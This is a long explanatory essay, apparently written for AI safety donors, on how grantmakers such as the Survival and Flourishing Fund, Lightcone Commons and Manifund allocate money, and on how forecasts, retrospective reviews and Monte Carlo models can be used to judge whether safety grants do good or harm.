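If the funder gives each recommender $250,000 to direct, Dana funds X and Eli funds Y. If the software averages their scores first, Z gets all $500,000.

Whether X deserves the money depends on why Eli rated it at zero. Eli may know nothing about X's field, in which case averaging dilutes Dana's knowledge with Eli's ignorance. Unusual projects are especially likely to lose under averaging, since few people understand them. But Dana may be wrong. Suppose a project is really worth 5, and six recommenders estimate its value with independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the six estimates will be about 7.5 on average, so a mediocre project will often have at least one recommender who rates it highly. The average of the six would typically be off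 by only 0.8.

The mistake is worse if the project does harm. Eli might have chosen zero because X is likely to provoke a political backlash, but Eli's curve can only withhold Eli's share of the money and can't stop Dana's grant.

The fund partly hedges against such mistakes with a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone's, weighted so that each person has equal influence. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. Human recommenders directed the rest, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Shapira (2026) explains in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and Fairness Track recommenders look for ways to empower people who have little power.

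In the 2025 grants, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. Thirty of the 88 grants came entirely from one track. A project can get nothing from the average even if most recommenders liked it, because participants take turns to give money and others may already have funded it up to the level set by the average.

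### Exaggeration and honest mistakes

A recommender gains nothing by multiplying every curve by ten, because the split depends only on the ratios between the curves. Exaggerating the value of a single organisation increases its share, but takes money from the recommender's other choices. In the first example, raising B's starting value to 8 moves $109,000 from A to B.

Funders can get more money to their personal favourites by understating how much they value an organisation that others will also fund. Suppose Dana and Eli each direct $500,000, and both value the next dollar to a well-known laboratory at 10. Each also has a different personal favourite, where they value the next dollar at 8, and each of the three organisations can use $500,000. If both are honest, they split the laboratory's costs and have $250,000 each left for their favourites. If Dana pretends to see no value in the laboratory,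 Eli pays for all of it. Dana's favourite then gets $500,000 and Eli's gets nothing.

Zvi, who has taken part in four of the fund's rounds, thinks such tricks are possible but too obvious to be worth trying. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he credits the fund with shutting out people who attempt them. This protection depends on somebody noticing, and a recommender who slightly distorts a dozen curves might escape the attention that a sudden zero rating for a popular laboratory would attract.

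Honest mistakes may distort the results more. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a first-time recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, whatever the applicant's size. The colleague extended some of them after the author objected. A commenter who may have been that colleague thought the limit made more sense in context, but agreed with the criticism overall.

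Such a limit can greatly change the allocation. Suppose a recommender has $3 million for two organisations whose first dollars are equally valuable, and the larger one could actually use $10 million. If the marginal value of funding falls in a straight line to zero at $1.7 million for both, each organisation gets $1.5 million. If it reaches zero at $10 million for the larger one, that organisation gets $2.56 million and the smaller one gets $0.44 million.

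Matching pledges caused more confusion. Since 2025, applicants have been able to take part of their funding as a pledge to match outside donations, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars per outside dollar. The software raises these applicants' evaluations to reflect the outside money they must attract. The increase is too large if the outside donors would have given to the same organisation anyway, or would otherwise have given to an equally good safety organisation. The first-time recommender suspects that several colleagues left the matching settings at their defaults, and says the organisers explained the details only at the very end.

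### Nine minutes per application

The fund told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. With roughly 200 applications in 2026, up from about 120 the year before, that is an average of nine minutes per application. Recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. They had at most 36 minutes on average for each of those, and less in practice because meetings and discussions took up a good deal of the 30 hours.

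The organisers asked recommenders to spend one hour looking over 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each from 0 to 4. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, which the first-time recommender found impossible. This recommender doesn't remember reading any application in full, and reports that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that recommenders had divided up the detailed evaluations. It also argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications.

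Zvi spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants. He still felt short of time. He writes that nobody could keep so many applications in mind and that the process was "clearly breaking down". He also found it hard to reduce so many conflicting considerations to a single number for the value of the next dollar. A recommender might admire a group's research, worry about its politics, and expect another funder to pay. The curve combines these judgements, so a reader can't tell which one lowered it.

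A recommender can draw a curve in minutes for an organisation they already know, but an unfamiliar project needs an investigation. If the recommender skips it, the project may get nothing, however good it is. A low score can therefore mean either that a recommender looked carefully and was unimpressed or that nobody looked. Donors who see only the final amounts can't tell which.

The first-time recommender estimated that the fund's grants produce over half the value a better system could achieve with the same budget. The estimate is one person's guess, made before the funders had decided on that year's grants. The recommender also liked the basic idea of the S-process, because it lets several people with different views each get their best projects funded while the funder keeps control.

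### The 2026 round

The main 2026 round closed on 22 April and announced its results on 30 September. Manifund puts the total as of mid-October at $63.13 million across 115 grants, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The Freedom Track directed $31.22 million, nearly eight times the upper end of the fund's estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

| Source of recommendations | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
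|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | $10.40 million |

The Freedom Track had already slightly exceeded its estimate in 2024, when the range was $1 million to $3 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Its 2025 estimate was also $2 million to $4 million. The estimates miss mainly because funders settle the budget and its division among recommenders only at the end. In 2026, the three Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with about $2.2 million each for the six on the Main Track. The funders' choice of which recommenders to trust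 therefore affected the result at least as much as any recommender's opinion of a particular applicant.

The track names are a poor guide to what the money funded. In 2025, applications that asked to be considered for the Freedom Track received $11.82 million from all sources, but that track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of their money went to applications that had not asked to be considered for the track. The fund said that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions between tracks meant less.

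Late decisions also make it hard for other donors to estimate *q*, the chance that somebody else would fill a gap. A donor who supported one of these applicants in June could not know whether the fund would give it nothing or a million dollars in September. The fund also makes Speculation Grants, which about 40 people can approve quickly from their own budgets. These grants help with urgent needs, and paid out over $8 million in April and May, but they don't make the size of the later grant any easier to predict.

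On 9 September Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, acknowledged more serious problems, writing that the process had created confusion, upset some evaluators and delayed decisions. The company had also declined to handle some grants that recommenders wanted to make. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

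The company consulted nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed grant proposals. It first gave recommenders the impression that this panel could approve or veto grants, an error for which Ashkie takes responsibility in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The panel's opinions were not binding, but the company used them when deciding which grants to refuse.

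These refusals address the main weakness of relying on enthusiasts, since someone can now stop a grant that one recommender loves and others consider dangerous. But they also shift power from recommenders to the company. Some panel members may compete with applicants for the same money. Three of the four members that agreed to be named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received grants in the 2025 round.

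### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the fund's software, launched a version of the S-process adapted for many funders. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), evaluators and funders enter the order in which they would distribute money. An evaluator might fund one project until the next dollar is worth no more there than at a second project, then fund both. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or a mixture of the two.

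When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount they both want it to have in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and wants a project to have $100,000, and another is giving away $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

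Under this rule, funders may still be tempted to let others pay for a popular project. But whenever one funder changes a budget or ranking, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all funders approve their own final grants. If one funder drops out of a shared project at the last minute, the others may drop out too.

Habryka also changed the parts of the process that recommenders had complained about. The application has four required sections. Evaluators may ignore projects outside their expertise, and the software gives matching pledges no special treatment. A new evaluator should expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work and another 20 to 30 hours per round. This is more time than the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggests, although evaluators can narrow the set of applications themselves.

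The platform pays evaluators 2 percent of the money they direct, with lower rates for very large funders. If the 15 evaluators divided the first round's expected $45 million equally, each would direct $3 million and earn up to $60,000. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what funders already like.

Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant, so the platform, like the original design, is open to controversial projects but weak at stopping harmful ones. Habryka can refuse to process a payment through the platform's legal entities, but the funder can still send the money directly. By 1 November the platform had not published a list of its first grants, although the forecasting site Manifold Markets had announced receiving $275,000.

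A donor with $100,000 can choose how much of the decision to delegate through the platform. Habryka suggests spending about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or about 50 to assess projects directly. A donor who already trusts an evaluator could finish in two or three hours.

### Relative values

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to spell out the reasoning that a marginal value function does not show. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) covers groups such as 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and the discussion site LessWrong. For each one, Sempere listed the questions whose answers are needed to quantify its impact, and estimated some of those answers. Sempere did not produce a ranking, which would have required settling the remaining questions and converting very different effects into one unit, and warned against using the evaluations for real decisions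 as they stood.

Sempere then tried asking for ratios. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two judging the relative value of 15 pieces of research. Software showed them two pieces at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. The software sorted the list from their answers, which takes far fewer comparisons than going through every pair.

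The answers differed greatly between researchers. Individual researchers were also inconsistent when the software derived the same comparison from different answers. For example, someone might call a book 10 times as valuable as a paper and the paper 10 times as valuable as a blog post, which implies a ratio of 100, but call the book only 20 times as valuable as the post. An S-process recommender who draws one curve per applicant is never checked in this way, so similar contradictions could go unnoticed.

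Another experiment from 2022, again with six researchers, applied ratios to nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Sempere concluded that the method suits quick evaluations and helps locate disagreements, but for important decisions recommended spending more time and modelling how each grant would have its effect.

### How often judges pick the better proposal

Agreement with experts is easier to measure than impact. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, with the better proposal in each pair labelled by experts. They estimated that humans would match the labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

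Suppose a judge's score is the quality that the labels measure plus random error, quality and error both follow bell curves, and the pairs are random. Matching the labels 77 percent of the time then corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between score and quality, so about 56 percent of the variation in scores reflects quality and the rest is error. A proposal that scores one standard deviation above average would be expected to be three-quarters of a standard deviation better than average.

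If three such judges made independent errors, their majority vote would match the labels about 87 percent of the time. This supports giving the Synthetic Mean Recommender some of the money. The gain in accuracy would be smaller if the judges talked first and adopted each other's mistakes, or if they had all read the same misleading summary.

Choosing between two research proposals is also easier than a recommender's task in the S-process. A recommender must estimate how much better one applicant is than another and how quickly the value of extra funding falls, often while comparing research with political advocacy. The labels are expert opinions, so matching them does not show that a proposal would reduce the risk.

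The best AI model in the study matched the labels 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 in the same simple model. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Recommenders short of time may reasonably use AI to find facts in long applications, but these results give them little reason to let it rank applicants.

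## Forecasts and look-backs on individual grants

Forecasts of dated public events can be checked later, unlike an expert's marginal value function, which doesn't specify any event that should follow from a grant. In August 2026 FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, used the tool on 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors at the end of July.

For each proposal, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* forecasts whether a named outsider will, by the end of 2028, take a publicly recorded step that requires some sacrifice and relies on the project's new work. For the campaign group ControlAI, 250 members of parliament would have to appear on its public statements. For the research group Transluce, two AI companies or government institutes would have to report using its tools in official model tests. FutureSearch's tool estimated the probability of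 each outcome if a donor gives nothing, part of the requested sum or all of it. Evaluating these 54 scenarios cost $57.

### Choosing a project and helping it

The success rate of funded projects can greatly overstate the effect of the grants, because careful donors pick good projects. Suppose strong teams succeed 60 percent of the time without a grant and weak teams 20 percent, and a grant raises either rate by 5 percentage points. Donors fund 80 of 100 strong teams and 20 of 100 weak ones. Funded projects then succeed 57 percent of the time and unfunded ones 28 percent. A forecaster who can't tell strong teams from weak ones will correctly predict a success rate 29 points higher for funded projects, but the grants account for only 5 of those points.

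FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more extreme case. The AI model Claude Opus 5 forecast a 62 percent chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a law pausing advanced AI training, and an 8 percent chance if it didn't. The model assumed that only a severe shock could get such a law passed within months and that the same shock would make a disaster likely, not that the pause itself would cause one.

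To avoid this, FutureSearch instructs its tool to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The method is meant for decisions that one known person will make soon and can't easily reverse. The instructions also account for other people's reactions, so the forecast for ControlAI includes donors whom a large public gift would attract or displace, and an anonymous gift would need a different forecast.

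It is hard to tell whether the instructions work, because only one of the three funding levels will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that at least one company tries to isolate causes by having AI forecast many combinations of circumstances, but that there are no studies of how well this works. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI's causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

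### Points per million dollars

Dividing each gain by the size of the request changes the order of the proposals. These are seven of the 18:

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | Probability with no gift | Probability with full gift | Gain in points | Points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians listed on its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 31 |
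| Token taxes | Official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 57 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | Outsider uses or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 6 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 76 |
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 200 |
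| Tarbell Center | Official proceedings twice cite journalism it supports | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 18 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 5 |

Among all 18, ControlAI drops from first place to sixth, and AI Safety Camp rises from joint twelfth to first. The camp can't use $1 million, so its 200 points represent a rate of one point for every $5,000, up to $50,000.

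Returns also fall within a single request, which these averages don't show. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, or 60 per $1 million, while the remaining $750,000 adds 16, or 21 per $1 million. For a donor with $100,000, the first rate is the better guide.

Dividing the forecast gain by the amount requested favours small proposals. The five largest requests average $2 million, nearly 11 times the average of the five smallest, but their average gain is only 1.4 times as large (16 points against 11.6). Returns may really fall that quickly, or FutureSearch may have set easier targets for smaller projects. The tool's forecasts may also depend more on the words "full funding" than on the amount. Errors matter more for small requests too. A one-point error in the forecast gain changes the result by 20 points per $1 million for the camp and by one point for ControlAI.

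The gains also depend on where FutureSearch set each threshold. Suppose ControlAI would end up with about 233 signatures without the gift and 281 with it, and each figure is uncertain, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. The chance of reaching 250 then rises from 39 to 70 percent, as in the forecast. With a threshold of 350, it would rise from 3 to 13 percent, so the same 48 extra signatures would look a third as valuable.

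The outcomes aren't equally important either, and FutureSearch warns that the order doesn't imply worthiness. At these rates, ControlAI is the better use of money only if reaching its 250 signatures is worth more than 6.5 times as much as getting two camp projects adopted. A donor may well think it is, but the forecasts don't help with that judgement.

The background research is uneven too. According to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, the proposal from Timaeus, an alignment research group, was from mid-2024. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, the organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. The gain of 3 points is low because the group no longer needs the money, whatever the quality of its research.

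### Track records

AI forecasters are now very good at ordinary questions. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and FutureSearch's AI forecaster came fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In another summer contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this margin was far too small to show which side was better.

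Questions about grants are harder in some ways. Few have a market price to start from, as some test questions do. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on one leaderboard had clearly beaten the prices they were given. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

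Two AI systems can also reach different answers from the same starting information. When FutureSearch gave three of its questions to Claude, Claude's probabilities with no gift were 25 percent for Transluce (against 21 from FutureSearch's tool), 55 for ControlAI (against 39) and 28 for GPAI Policy Lab (against 11). Claude had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but it had also found that GPAI Policy Lab's head advises the EU on its AI law, which FutureSearch's tool had missed. Such errors partly cancel when a donor subtracts the probability at one funding level from the probability at another, but two of these three gaps are larger than most of the gains in the table.

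Human grantmakers' predictions about their own grants have a longer record. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 predictions that staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made and scored. A typical prediction might give a 70 percent chance that a grantee will reach some milestone within a year. The analysis used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. A forecaster could get about that score by sorting events into two equal groups, in which 68 percent and 32 percent of events happen, and giving those probabilities.

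That is useful but modest, and most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to make. Events that staff had considered over 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such events. The person who made a prediction usually also judged whether it had come true, which may have made the results look better than they were. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* describes a similar pattern in 198 forecasts. Likely events happened somewhat less often than its researchers had expected, unlikely events happened somewhat more often, and work tended to take longer than planned. Neither record includes a test of predictions about what would have happened without the grant.

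Experts may be worse at predicting the results of research grants than their confidence suggests. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well experts and an AI system could predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better in experiments. On 45 difficult pairs, teams of five human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A specially built AI system was right 77 percent of the time on a larger and easier set, and 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished projects.

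This makes it harder to interpret the finding by Baig and colleagues that AI models often disagree with experts about safety proposals. A model that disagrees with experts may still predict results well if the experts predict them badly. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.22 between AI and expert scores for grant proposals, and the same doubt applies to that figure. Only the projects' later results could show which scores were better.

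### The first grant to Timaeus

Looking back at old grants avoids the problem of prediction, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the money. Manifund's best example is Timaeus. In August 2023, four people to whom Manifund had given budgets for grants, whom it calls regrantors, provided the group's first $143,000. Three years later, Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* valued that contribution at $7.6 million, by treating Timaeus as if it were a start-up company:

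> credit for Resolution's grant: 20% × $160 million = $32 million
>
> growth since 2023: $32 million ÷ $599,700 raised that year ≈ 53
>
> value of the first grant: $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

This is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had spent on all its regranting. The 20 percent is a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus. The stake would be worth $19 million at 50 percent and $1.9 million at 5 percent.

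The comparison with a start-up also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first investors would have kept 51 percent of their original share. Their stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. More fundamentally, a company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, whereas a grant is money that an organisation has yet to spend. Coefficient's $160 million shows that a well-informed funder has high hopes for Resolution, not that the research will succeed.

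Manifund also credits its regrantors with everything that followed from their money. The founder of Timaeus said the grant let the group start "months earlier", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later that autumn. Suppose that without the first grant, the project had a 10 percent chance of never starting and would otherwise have lost 5 percent of its value to delay. The grant would then account for 14.5 percent of the value, or $1.1 million of the $7.6 million. That would still be almost eight times the size of the grant, so the grant may have been excellent even if the published figure is several times too high.

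### Chosen successes and whole rounds

In August 2026, Manifund described Timaeus and several other early successes in a fundraising appeal for its next regranting programme. It argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value. This is reasonable if one success outweighs the cost of every grant, including the failures, and Manifund did compare Timaeus with its whole budget.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem when donors use such stories to decide whom to trust, as Manifund suggests they do by looking at who has made the best returns. Suppose 50 equally skilled funders each support 20 projects, and every project has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a great success. About five funders will have one by luck. They will write about it, and the other 45 will have nothing comparable to report, although their next grants are just as promising.

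Hand-picked failures are no better as evidence. *Review of past grants* singles out a $100,000 grant that EA Funds, the parent organisation of the Long-Term Future Fund, made in 2022 for a video game about an AI safety problem. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. A funder that takes risks should expect some failures like this, and one case doesn't show whether it has too many.

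Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, came closer to a fair test by going through all 28 grants from two of the fund's rounds at least two years later. Sempere left out five because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23:

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
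| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or exceeded expectations. If the six grants with little information also did, the share would be 74 percent. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 percent. Sempere relied mainly on quick internet searches, and follow-up on some of the grants showed that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so counting a lack of information as failure would have been unfair to them.

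The ratings also compare each project with what Sempere expected of it, so they don't measure how much good it did. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, whose new AI safety videos averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. Sempere could not tell whether the videos had produced researchers or donors. The grant-by-grant assessments stayed private because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. Keeping them private makes the ratings harder for outsiders to check.

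In a fair review, the reviewers would include every grant from a fixed period and decide in advance what counts as success. They could check every grant briefly, then investigate all the apparent successes and disasters and a random sample of the rest. They would have to weight that sample to represent all the ordinary grants. If a few grants produce most of the value, a small random sample alone could miss them. When one grant in 50 is a great success, a random sample of 20 has a two-thirds chance of including none.

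Funders should also follow up applicants who narrowly missed a grant, as Thomas-Walters proposes for training programmes. A funder could get better evidence by choosing at random among proposals it considers equally good. FutureSearch's forecasts imply that full funding raises the chance of success from 33 to 47 percent on average. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 180 funded and 180 unfunded proposals. Reviewers in the first grantmaking.ai round endorsed 91, so a test would need roughly four rounds of that size, and more if grantmaking.ai's much smaller grants have smaller effects.

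## How results change when inputs and assumptions vary

Controlled tests of grants would take years, and donors have to decide sooner. Changing one input at a time, as in the table for the $1 million research example, shows which guesses matter most. But several guesses can be wrong at once, so modellers replace each number with a range and vary them all together.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

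Suppose a result is the product of three inputs, and each is equally likely to be a tenth of its best guess, equal to it, or ten times as high. That makes 27 equally likely combinations. If the best guesses multiply to 1, the results run from 0.001 to 1,000, with a median of 1 and a mean of about 51. The combination in which all three inputs are high contributes 73 percent of that mean, and the four highest results together contribute 95 percent.

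The mean depends mostly on the upper ends of the input ranges. Lowering each input's top value from 10 to 5 cuts the mean from 51 to 8, while lowering each bottom value from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts it only to 49. The mean can therefore depend on hastily chosen upper limits even when the modeller has researched every best guess carefully.

The mean also depends on whether the inputs move together. If all three are always high or low at the same time, it rises to 334. If two of them always move in opposite directions, they cancel out and the mean is only 3.7.

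Most inputs can take any value in a range, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the result, thousands of times over. Suppose a model multiplies three independent inputs, and the modeller is 90 percent sure that each is within a factor of ten of its best guess. If the uncertainty in each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean result is 19 times the median, and the highest 5 percent of results contribute 78 percent of the mean.

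When a donor compares two AI safety groups, the simulation should draw each shared input once in each run and use that value for both groups. If it draws the probability of catastrophe separately for each group, one group will often look far better than the other only because the two were given different probabilities.

### The cross-cause model

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a Monte Carlo model that compares existential risk projects with global health and animal welfare work. For each of 150,000 simulated futures, the model draws values for the inputs and randomly determines whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens. In most futures the project makes no difference. In a few it causes extinction, and in a few others it prevents extinction and the model credits it with the people who live afterwards.

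The default small project on AI alignment has a 96.4 percent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that the effect is good, so the project has a 2.5 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 1.1 percent chance of raising it. A bad effect is 30 percent as large as a good one.

For a project costing at least $8 billion, the default chance of no effect is 97.3 percent, so the much bigger project is slightly less likely to achieve anything. A commenter thought the bigger project should be more likely to have an effect, and one of the developers agreed. Another developer defended the general pessimism about what money can achieve, arguing that if alignment is very hard, no sum may be enough, and if it is easy, the donation isn't needed. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, the developer argued, somebody still has to persuade AI companies to adopt the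 solution.

When the model assumes a long future and uses the developers' preferred inputs, existential risk projects have the highest expected value. But the calculated mean swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilises only after billions of simulations. If a project changes the outcome in one future out of 100,000, a run of 150,000 simulations contains only one or two such futures. The mean then depends on whether the project prevented or caused extinction in those futures, how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, and how fast it would have spread through space.

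Rethink Priorities also warns that the model draws its inputs independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would spread fastest, their expected value could be hugely negative.

A donor choosing between two AI safety organisations avoids much of this instability because the size of the future cancels out, but the chance of doing harm cancels out only if it is the same for both organisations.

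### When the result turns negative

Let *g* be the chance that an effect is good, if there is one, and let *h* be the size of a bad effect divided by the size of a good one. The expected effect is proportional to:

> *g* − (1 − *g*) × *h*

This is positive as long as *h* is less than *g*/(1 − *g*).

| Chance that an effect is good | Value lost if harm is 30% as large as the benefit | Value lost if harm is as large as the benefit | Harm that cancels the benefit |
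|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 82% | 1.2 times the benefit |
| 70% | 13% | 43% | 2.3 times the benefit |
| 90% | 3% | 11% | 9 times the benefit |

With the cross-cause model's defaults, the possibility of harm reduces the expected value by only 13 percent, and bad effects would have to be almost eight times larger than assumed to make it negative. The 96.4 percent chance of no effect makes the expected value much smaller but can't change its sign. The important assumption is that a project does less damage when it causes harm than good when it succeeds.

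### How safety research could do harm

Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which brought in money and sped up development. The usual example is training from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped develop and which made chatbots useful enough to attract millions of customers. Dickens also suspects that work on today's models draws researchers away from theoretical work that would matter more for superintelligent AI.

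A small speed-up in AI development can cancel the benefit of a grant. In the worked example, $1 million of research averts 1.9 microdooms. Suppose an extra year to prepare would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. The research then does net harm if it brings advanced AI forward by more than about 100 minutes. If the next $1 million speeds AI up as much as the average $1 million of the $3.5 billion recorded since 2007, it does net harm if the whole field has brought advanced AI forward by more than about eight months.

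Research can do harm by making a system safer. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Without the research, the risk is 15 percent and the company holds the system back. With the research, the risk is 8 percent, so the company releases it, and the risk rises from zero to 8 percent. If the company would have released the system anyway, the research lowers the risk by 7 percentage points. On these figures, the research does harm on balance if there was more than a 47 percent chance that the company would have held back. This calculation overstates the harm if holding back would only have delayed the release.

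One reply is that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their products do what customers want, so they would have done the most marketable safety research themselves. In that case a donor who pays for it does little harm or good. The alignment researchers surveyed earlier seemed to take a similar view of their field's influence on the speed of AI development. Another reply is that the field should continue while its value is uncertain, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A critic doubted that stopping is easier, because people whose salaries depend on a programme will resist ending it.

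These arguments apply to some projects more than others. Theoretical work that helps only with much more powerful systems is unlikely to improve this year's products, and companies have little reason to pay for it. A method that makes current models more obedient carries a greater risk of speeding up AI development. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, describes how the fund screens out grants with a high enough chance of causing serious harm, especially by speeding up AI development or making dangerous AI look safe. The fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5, so they can record expected harm as a negative score, which a recommender in the S-process can't do with a marginal value function.

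### Rules that penalise risk

Some donors would rather do a little good for certain than gamble on doing a lot. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, replaces expected value with rules that give extra weight to bad results. One rule ranks the possible results of a gift from worst to best and gives the worst ones more weight than their probabilities alone would.

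A donor who cares only about expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain in exchange for a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. A more cautious donor might require at least a 3 percent chance. In a simple version of the rule, this cautious donor raises the probability of each good result to the power of 1.31. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe then counts as about one in 76 million, while a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one counts as slightly more than one in ten million. The cautious donor therefore rejects a project that carries both chances, even though it is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

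The rule especially penalises small donors. Splitting a project's cost equally among ten donors makes each donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe ten times smaller, but the rule gives that chance about 20 times less weight. As a result, ten donors could each refuse to fund a tenth of a project that any one of them would have funded in full.

In a companion report, Duffy applied several rules to hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk in general, counting only benefits in the next 120 to 180 years. The table shows the value per $1,000. The expected value column is in years of healthy life and the others are in risk-weighted units, so figures are comparable only within a column.

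| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected value | Extra weight on worst-ranked results | Extra weight on largest harms | Extra weight on worst estimates of the change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 844 | −16 | 100 | 630 |
| B | 20% | 55% | 806 | −500 | −500 | −400 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 374 | about 0 | 63 | 250 |
| D | 90% | 55% | 200 | −63 | −40 | 40 |
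| Malaria nets | – | – | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

Projects A and B have almost the same expected value, but B is worse than doing nothing under all three risk-averse rules. Projects C and D differ only in the chance that an effect is good. Raising that chance from 55 to 90 percent doesn't quite double the expected value, but it turns the project's value from negative to positive under the rule that weights the largest harms. For a risk-averse donor, evidence that a project won't backfire can therefore be worth more than evidence that its benefits are larger.

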